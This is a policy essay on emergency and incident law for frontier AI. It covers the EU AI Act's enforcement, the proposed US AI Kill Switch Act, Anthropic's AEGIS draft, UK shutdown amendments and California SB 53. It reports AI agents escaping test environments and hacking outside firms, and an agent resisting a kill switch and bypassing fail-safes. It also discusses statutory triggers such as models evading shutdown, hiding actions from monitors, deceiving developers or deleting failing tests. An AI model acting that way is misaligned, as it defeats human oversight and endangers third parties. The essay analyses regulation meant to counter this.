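The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, fills in many of the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last of these applies specifically to models with systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a safety framework that states in advance which levels of risk they would accept. They must also give the AI Office a report on each covered model when they release it. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that signatories have promised to reassess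 risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable.

The Code also defines "without undue delay" by setting deadlines for a first report. A signatory must report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten. Even two days is a long time when someone is trying to stop a runaway system, so the deadlines are better suited to learning from an incident than to managing it.

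Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply equally to companies that refuse to sign. Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other companies must demonstrate it in some other adequate way. A signatory therefore cannot drop the Code without consequences, although breaking it does not automatically break the law.

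Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal shows the practical value of having a statute behind the Code, since the AI Office can still demand to know how Meta complies with the Act.

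### What the Commission can now do

The duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained several enforcement powers.

| Power | What it allows | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demanding documents and explanations from a provider | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
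| Evaluations | Testing a model directly, with compulsory access | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Requiring a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with sales below €500 million.

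The Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Such a channel would have helped the employees in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, who were alarmed but did not know whom in government to tell.

The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. The second, which also covered copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The requests were titled "Simple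 request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of testing environments and hacked outside organisations. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to the summary of the Euronews report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Supporters of AI legislation had this kind of case in mind, since under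 a voluntary arrangement officials could only have accepted the documents or requested more.

The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. It received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

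Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and information requests are normally the first step in an investigation. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, is right that requests alone don't enforce the Act. Developers won't know how seriously to take Article 55 until the Commission first rejects a risk assessment.

### Whether the duties begin before release

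The strongest argument for AI legislation is that it can apply before anyone gets hurt. Lawyers and politicians disagree, however, about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company is still testing, which weakens this argument for the Act.

Those who doubt that the Act covers unreleased models can point to its definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models in research and development before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. He thinks applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament go further and argue that current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in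 The New Indian Express. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it could treat an escape during internal research as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development.

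The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But the text does exclude research, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to rely on that exclusion in court. The Commission's argument is easier to make against a company that already sells models in the EU than against one that develops a powerful model and only uses it internally.

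Even the power to withdraw a model has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could claim to have shut down the offending model and switched to another. He would like regulators to spell out the measures they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes a safety problem. A withdrawal also applies only to the EU market, so the developer could still run the same model in California.

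### Ebers's objection that the Act is not truly risk-based

The Commission presents the Act as risk-based, meaning that greater risks should face stricter rules. Ebers supports that principle but thinks the Act often departs from it. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association supported his research, which is a possible source of bias, but his arguments can be judged on their merits.

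Ebers first objects that the Act weighs risks without weighing benefits. An opaque AI system might diagnose a disease more accurately than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. He also argues that legislators chose the high-risk categories through political bargaining, with little evidence of actual harm. The categories are broad lists of uses, so they can cover a harmless tool for finding duplicates in a dataset, yet the Act leaves out military AI.

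He thinks the rules for general-purpose models fit the principle even less well. Risk normally means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so nobody can calculate either, and he thinks the Act's definition of systemic risk gives companies little guidance.

Virkkunen only restates the claim Ebers disputes in calling the Act "clear, risk-based and durable", as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. A better reply is that Willis and colleagues could not put a probability on an AI catastrophe either, and legislators who had to wait for one could never act against a new danger before it caused a disaster. Requiring a company to investigate a risk is reasonable precisely when nobody knows how large it is. Ebers's objection is stronger against the high-risk categories, where hospitals and employers have years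 of experience that legislators could have used.

Ebers wants to keep the Act. He thinks the Commission can fix much of it through guidelines and amendments, including by basing the systemic-risk threshold on better evidence than the amount of computation used to train a model.

### The charge that the Act neglects catastrophe

Someone worried mainly about extinction or mass death could object that the Act does too little. Most of its provisions cover AI in ordinary products and decisions, and its military exemption leaves out some of the most dangerous uses. Its rules for models set no level of danger at which a developer must stop. A company can comply by assessing and mitigating a risk, and the Act doesn't say what the company must do if mitigation fails.

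The charge is fair against the 2021 proposal, but less so against the final Act. The Commission explicitly includes biological attacks and loss of control among the systemic risks, and it can order a provider to withdraw a model. Benifei thinks the Act correctly anticipated agents going rogue, and is more worried about whether the AI Office has the resources and political backing to enforce it.

The staffing figures give him some reason to worry. Virkkunen told the Parliament earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125, and AP reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The 40 or so safety specialists have to follow every leading developer in the world, and those developers can offer them much higher salaries.

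A statute also can't fully solve the problem of getting access to models. It took the EU months to test Mythos after American export-control orders, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, but these are of little use if another government prevents a company from handing over the model.

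### Ageing thresholds and the cost to firms

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as the technology improves. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^25 FLOP, while cheaper chips let companies cross that threshold with models that are years behind the leaders'. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk in 2024, but the Commission expected that to change. If the number grew to a hundred, the AI Office would have to spread its few safety specialists over many models that don't need them.

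The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself and which take effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object. It can also add benchmarks and indicators unrelated to computation. This process is much faster than passing a new law. Even so, the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25, more than two years after legislators adopted it.

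Raising the threshold could remove models from the category while they are still dangerous. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might stop counting as advanced once better models appear, even though it would be just as dangerous. The fixed threshold keeps such a model in the category as long as the Commission doesn't raise it, which is a reason to add new tests first.

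Companies also complain about cost. Ebers notes that the Act applies alongside EU laws on data protection, medical devices and machinery, and that the requirements overlap and sometimes involve different authorities. For example, data protection law and the AI Act both impose transparency duties, but these differ in scope and content. A small company that makes AI-based medical software may have to satisfy two sets of officials about the same feature.

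That is a serious cost, but it comes mostly from the rules for high-risk systems. The systemic-risk duties fall on developers that could afford a training run that cost tens of millions of euros in 2024. Testing and security add to these developers' expenses but don't threaten their survival. The larger problem may be diplomatic. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, and most providers of the leading models are American. A Commission that fears retaliation might leave its strongest powers under the Act unused.

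### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Critics can reasonably say that a law which lawmakers postpone before applying it isn't a dependable protection, but the amendments left the duties on model providers in place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

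| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
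| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The new ban took effect on schedule. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, not the AI Act.

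The Omnibus did limited harm to the AI Act's provisions on catastrophic risk, since it did not change the systemic-risk threshold or postpone the enforcement of Article 55. But it delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and these systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas and water supply. Until then, the Act will put enforceable safety duties on companies that train powerful general-purpose models, but not on companies that sell grid operators AI systems to keep their networks stable.

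## The case for emergency powers written for AI

Suppose a faulty AI system starts disconnecting power stations, and the grid operator can't tell whether the fault lies in its own software or in the general-purpose model underneath. Someone has to decide within hours whether to cut off that model, which thousands of other businesses also use. General emergency plans would get generators to hospitals but might give nobody authority over the developer. Rules for developers would require the company to assess its risks in advance and report the incident within days, but they rarely specify who takes charge in the meantime.

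Supporters of a third approach want legislators to settle that question beforehand. Legislators would name an official who can give orders to AI companies in an emergency, list the orders that official can give, and make sure the companies can obey them. The main powers would stay unused until something went wrong, as in general emergency law, but would apply to the firms that build and run the models, as in AI-specific law.

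In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of planning. They expect the danger to grow as companies build AI into essential services, because one critical failure could then disrupt several networks at once and make existing weaknesses worse. They think comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the damage.

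### The proposal for Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that studies extreme risks, made the case for British emergency powers written for AI in its September 2025 report, *Preparing for AI security incidents*. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes the report's central finding, that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The CLTR also objected that Britain's safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies.

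According to TIME, the report covers emergencies such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It recommends that officials be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to their models during an emergency.

Officials would probably need information first. If attackers were using a chatbot to break into hospital networks, the government would want to know which accounts they were using, what the chatbot had told them, and whether other models had the same weakness. The company might want to help but hesitate to hand over customers' conversations without a legal order. If it couldn't fix the weakness quickly, officials would then need to restrict access to the chatbot.

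A government can use both powers without having supervised the model's training. TIME suggests that other places with limited jurisdiction could therefore adopt such a law. Britain can't easily tell a Californian company how to train a model, but it has a much better claim to decide what that company offers people in Britain during a crisis.

Preparing for dangerous models does not fully replace regulating them. An official who waits until an emergency to ask how a model works will judge the answers badly, so the government needs some information from developers beforehand. The CLTR seems to have accepted that preparedness needs AI legislation, since the report's subtitle, as listed by Longterm Wiki, is "Improving emergency preparedness with the UK AI bill and beyond".

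The claim that governments lack powers over AI companies is harder to defend in the United States. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, which Lawfare called "a global kill switch". The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, but according to Just Security, the most likely basis is a 2018 export control law.

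That episode changes the argument for powers written for AI, because the American government could already stop a model, at least in some circumstances. But nobody outside the government knew what test it had applied. A law written for AI could limit the government as well as empower it, by publicly defining what counts as an emergency and specifying who reviews the decision.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

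The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, sets out emergency powers for AI in detail. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

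- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at prevailing US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The first condition is in dollars, but a rough conversion into FLOP is possible. Assume that renting a chip costs $2 an hour and that the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

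$100,000,000 ÷ $2 = 5 × 10^7 chip-hours

5 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

On these assumptions, the threshold is about seven times the EU's figure of 10^25. If the rental price halved, the threshold would double to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, so falling prices would exempt larger and larger models. The Secretary could correct for this when updating the definitions, which would be required every year.

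The other two conditions leave larger gaps. A start-up could release a dangerous model in January and stay outside the law until the following year. A company that used a model only internally would never be covered, so the law would not apply to the situation that frightened the employees in Wasil and colleagues' scenario. A developer that published its model's weights might also fall outside the law, although the bill tells the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when revising the definitions.

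Companies under the law would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk, including slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In the grid example, the last measure might let the operator keep the grid running with last month's model while engineers examined the new one.

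This duty is preventive and probably the most useful part of the bill, because an order to shut down a system achieves nothing if the switch doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. The bill would be stronger if it also required companies to rehearse a shutdown.

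### When the Secretary could give an order

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
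- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four conditions requires harm, so the Secretary could act well before a catastrophe. The last condition is far broader than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident, so shutting down a national service over a deleted test would be hard to defend.

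None of this applies to behaviour during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". Some exclusion is sensible, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a company shouldn't have to fear an emergency order for finding it. But the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered it. The government could answer that a test is no longer controlled once agents attack an outside company. Congress could settle the point by ending the exclusion whenever a system affects anyone outside the test.

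The timing has another flaw. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have happened already and gives the company 15 days to report it. California allows only 24 hours in the most urgent cases. The Secretary could subpoena more information, but would first have to know there was something to ask about.

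Once the Secretary gave an order, the company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify this, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

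The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Congress could copy the 30-day limit in Britain's Civil Contingencies Act without slowing the first response.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum penalty and keep most of its revenue. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would probably worry such a company more.

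PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as in committee in late August. Rep. Ted Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass it in 2026 because closed-weight models were already hacking other companies, in an interview his office republished (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). But by mid-October, Congress had passed no AI law and was out of session until after the November elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

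### Anthropic's draft and the British amendments

Anthropic has proposed a different bill to American legislators, the draft AEGIS Act. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

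The procedure starts with independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could not stop the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. The draft would forbid every other federal agency or official to do so.

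Most of the draft resembles ordinary AI-specific legislation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, it includes duties to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. The draft would also override state and local rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so its effect on safety depends partly on what state and local governments would otherwise have required.

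Anthropic would be subject to the law it is proposing, and it lost nearly three weeks of access to its best models after the June order, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

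In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add shutdown powers to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote the first amendment, which Parliament published as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the proposal, according to Computer Weekly.

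Sobel's amendment would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or information system was compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment gives no figure for deaths or losses, but defines "catastrophic risk" as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

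The proposal covers rehearsal and oversight more thoroughly than the American bill. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister, take part in regular exercises, and complete a review before restarting. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed premises or turned off systems to enforce the rules, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

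The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

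| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers an order | What the order can do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident, including some that cause no harm | Anything from suspending one account to full shutdown | In committee in late August |
| AEGIS draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Suspend a model | Anthropic was pitching it to legislators in October |
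| Sobel's amendment | Government minister | A compromised system that poses a catastrophic risk | Shut down a data centre or AI system | Not considered by the Commons by 3 June |
| Clement-Jones's amendment | Government | A malfunctioning model or a threat to national security | Shut down an AI system or data centre | Government rejected the idea in September |

The proposals also apply to different companies. An order under the American bill goes to the company that offers the model. If the model has copied itself onto computers rented from someone else, that company may be unable to turn the copy off. Sobel's powers apply to the data centre, so a minister could have the copy turned off without knowing who built it, provided the data centre was in Britain and the amendment's other conditions were met. A law that covered both kinds of company would deal with more escapes than either proposal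 alone.

### A trigger that does not wait for harm

Alejandro Ortega's *Proposal for an Incident Regime That Tracks and Counters Threats to National Security Posed by AI Systems* (2025) would require developers to write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier model, explaining why the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens the developer's claim. The developer would notify a government agency, which would help decide how to change the company's safety and security procedures.

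Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur attack a power grid, because the safeguards block such requests. A researcher then finds a prompt that reliably gets past them. Nobody has attacked anything, so a rule that counted deaths or financial losses would not apply. Under Ortega's definition, the discovery is already an incident because the claim relied on the safeguards. It would also be an incident if the developer found that a test had underestimated the model's abilities.

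Ortega compares AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. The nuclear comparison is helpful because American plant operators must report some failures of safety equipment even when no radiation escapes. Regulators can then learn from these failures while the problems are still easy to fix.

The definition has two weaknesses. A developer who claims very little has less to report, so the agency would need the power to reject a vague safety case before deployment. And people find ways around chatbots' safeguards all the time, so the agency might receive more reports than its staff could read. For both reasons, a weakened safety claim is a good reason to require a report or open an investigation, but not to order a shutdown. A legislature could require reports at this low threshold and reserve compulsory orders for more serious evidence.

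### Whether switching off models at home would help

The British government rejected a call for an AI kill switch on 11 September 2026. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) reported that the government preferred to rely on companies' responsibility for their products, research by its AI Security Institute, and better defences for essential services.

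The government is right that a British switch could not stop a model in another country from attacking British networks over the internet. But Clement-Jones's proposal was narrower than turning off AI. If a failing system runs in a British data centre, or a British water company depends on it, an order could reduce the damage in Britain even though development continued abroad. Governments similarly close airports during epidemics to limit the harm at home, even though they don't expect this to end the epidemic elsewhere.

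A better objection is that using emergency powers could do harm. British organisations depend on American and Chinese models, including for defence against hackers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools to discover a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70 percent of websites use. A minister who cut off a model during a cyberattack might take tools away from the people trying to repair the damage. Companies might also delay releases in a country whose government could suddenly withdraw them. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers already delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU.

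The government's position was less settled than its statement suggested. Howse (2026) had reported a week earlier, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October, the government proposed a clause that, according to Smith, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Inspection is different from shutdown, but a government seeking powers over foreign developers can't consistently argue that British law is useless because the developers are abroad.

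### Shutdown or something narrower

Many incidents don't require a shutdown. If a criminal is using a stolen account to write malicious software, the company can close that account without affecting millions of other customers. If one feature lets a model run code on other people's computers, the company can disable that feature. The June order against Anthropic targeted foreign nationals but took two models away from everybody, partly because the company had no reliable way to separate foreign nationals from its other users.

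This objection applies most strongly to Sobel's amendment. A data centre may hold hospital records and payment systems as well as AI models, and closing it could cause the kind of disruption the amendment is meant to prevent. A minister could choose to shut down only the AI system, but the amendment mentions no milder order, such as removing one group of users.

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, so it answers the objection better than its name suggests. Narrow orders would also be more practical, because officials can only ask for controls that a company has already built. Full shutdown would still be necessary when the model itself was the problem and engineers couldn't tell which of its users or functions were safe.

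### How high to set the threshold

Critics of the AEGIS draft worry that its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage would make the government wait too long. Business Today notes that AI agents escaped from test environments and ran destructive commands in recent incidents, but none of these caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define the risks that developers must plan for, but they are much more restrictive in the AEGIS draft, where they limit the government's power to intervene.

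Anthropic's supporters can reply that the figures refer to threatened harm, so a judge could suspend a model before anyone was hurt. A high threshold also makes it harder for officials to misuse the power against a company they dislike. Both points are fair, but the word "imminent" is likely to cause more delay than the dollar figure, because a model that has secretly copied itself could threaten far more than $1 billion in damage even if no one could show when the damage would start.

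The court procedure adds to the delay. The 72 hours begin only when an evaluator finishes an assessment, and the Commerce Department must then prepare a case for the judge. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but only after they receive the evidence. This schedule would work if the department wanted to postpone a planned release, but it would work badly for a model that was already spreading between computers.

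The Kill Switch Act allows a faster response, but it lets one official stop a major company's product before any court has looked at the evidence. A legislature could combine the two procedures by letting the Secretary give an order that takes effect at once but lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it. It could also set a lower threshold for suspending a few accounts than for shutting down a model that millions of people use.

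## AI laws joined to emergency systems: the American states and the EU

Some American states have connected AI law to emergency management without creating a shutdown power. California and Illinois require AI developers to report serious incidents to the state agencies that coordinate the response to floods and other disasters. New York has them report to its financial regulator. The EU has detailed laws on both AI and emergencies, but few provisions connect them.

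### The developers that California covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. California's threshold is ten times the EU's. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. Later training of the same model counts towards the total, as in the EU.

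Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

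- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The harm must come from one incident, so ten separate cyberattacks costing $200 million each would not meet the definition. The Act also does not count lost equity as property damage, so a market panic that cut the value of shares by billions would not meet it either.

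Emergency statutes, including Britain's, rarely contain numerical thresholds like these. Californian legislators changed their casualty threshold during 2025. It was more than 100 deaths in a July analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) and 50 in a later Assembly analysis.

### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

Every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't prescribe how strict any of this must be, so a company could comply easily by promising very little, although its competitors and the public would be able to see that it had done so.

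Under the Act, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But it can change the framework without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. This requirement improves on the proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act, which leaves out purely internal use. Emergency staff in California could learn about a worrying model before its release, if the developer's summary is candid.

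### What counts as an incident

The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

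Only the last kind can occur before anybody suffers harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under the first item until someone is hurt with them. A model that escapes and breaks into another company's computers may not qualify either, unless someone is injured or the model deceived its developer in the way the Act describes. This suits an emergency office poorly, because it needs to know about stolen weights while it can still prepare.

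The Act's whistleblower rules define an incident slightly more broadly, so a theft of weights that damages property counts even if nobody is injured. Legislators could have used the same wording for the reporting duty.

OpenAI opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024 but has since asked the state to strengthen its law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked for a requirement to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI made the request after its own agents escaped during a test. The requirement would at least make developers look for incidents that the current definition may miss.

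A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. That authority doesn't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services, so the state's emergency managers might hear about the most urgent dangers only if the authority chose to inform them.

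### What the emergency office can do with a report

An earlier 2025 version of the bill would have sent incident reports to California's attorney general. Legislators then switched to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response and houses its cybersecurity centre. The change makes sense because emergency managers already know whom to call at hospitals and power companies, whereas a prosecutor's office is good at establishing who broke the law.

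But legislators gave the office very little power over developers. It must set up a way for companies and the public to report incidents, and it must review the companies' reports. It may also review the public's reports, and it may share the companies' reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing them, it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The Act does not let the office inspect a developer, demand further information, or order a developer to change or switch off a model.

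Suppose a developer reports that it has lost control of a model, which has disrupted a hospital network and injured patients. The office could warn other hospitals and send its cybersecurity staff to help. To have the model restricted, the office would have to persuade the company or find authority in another law.

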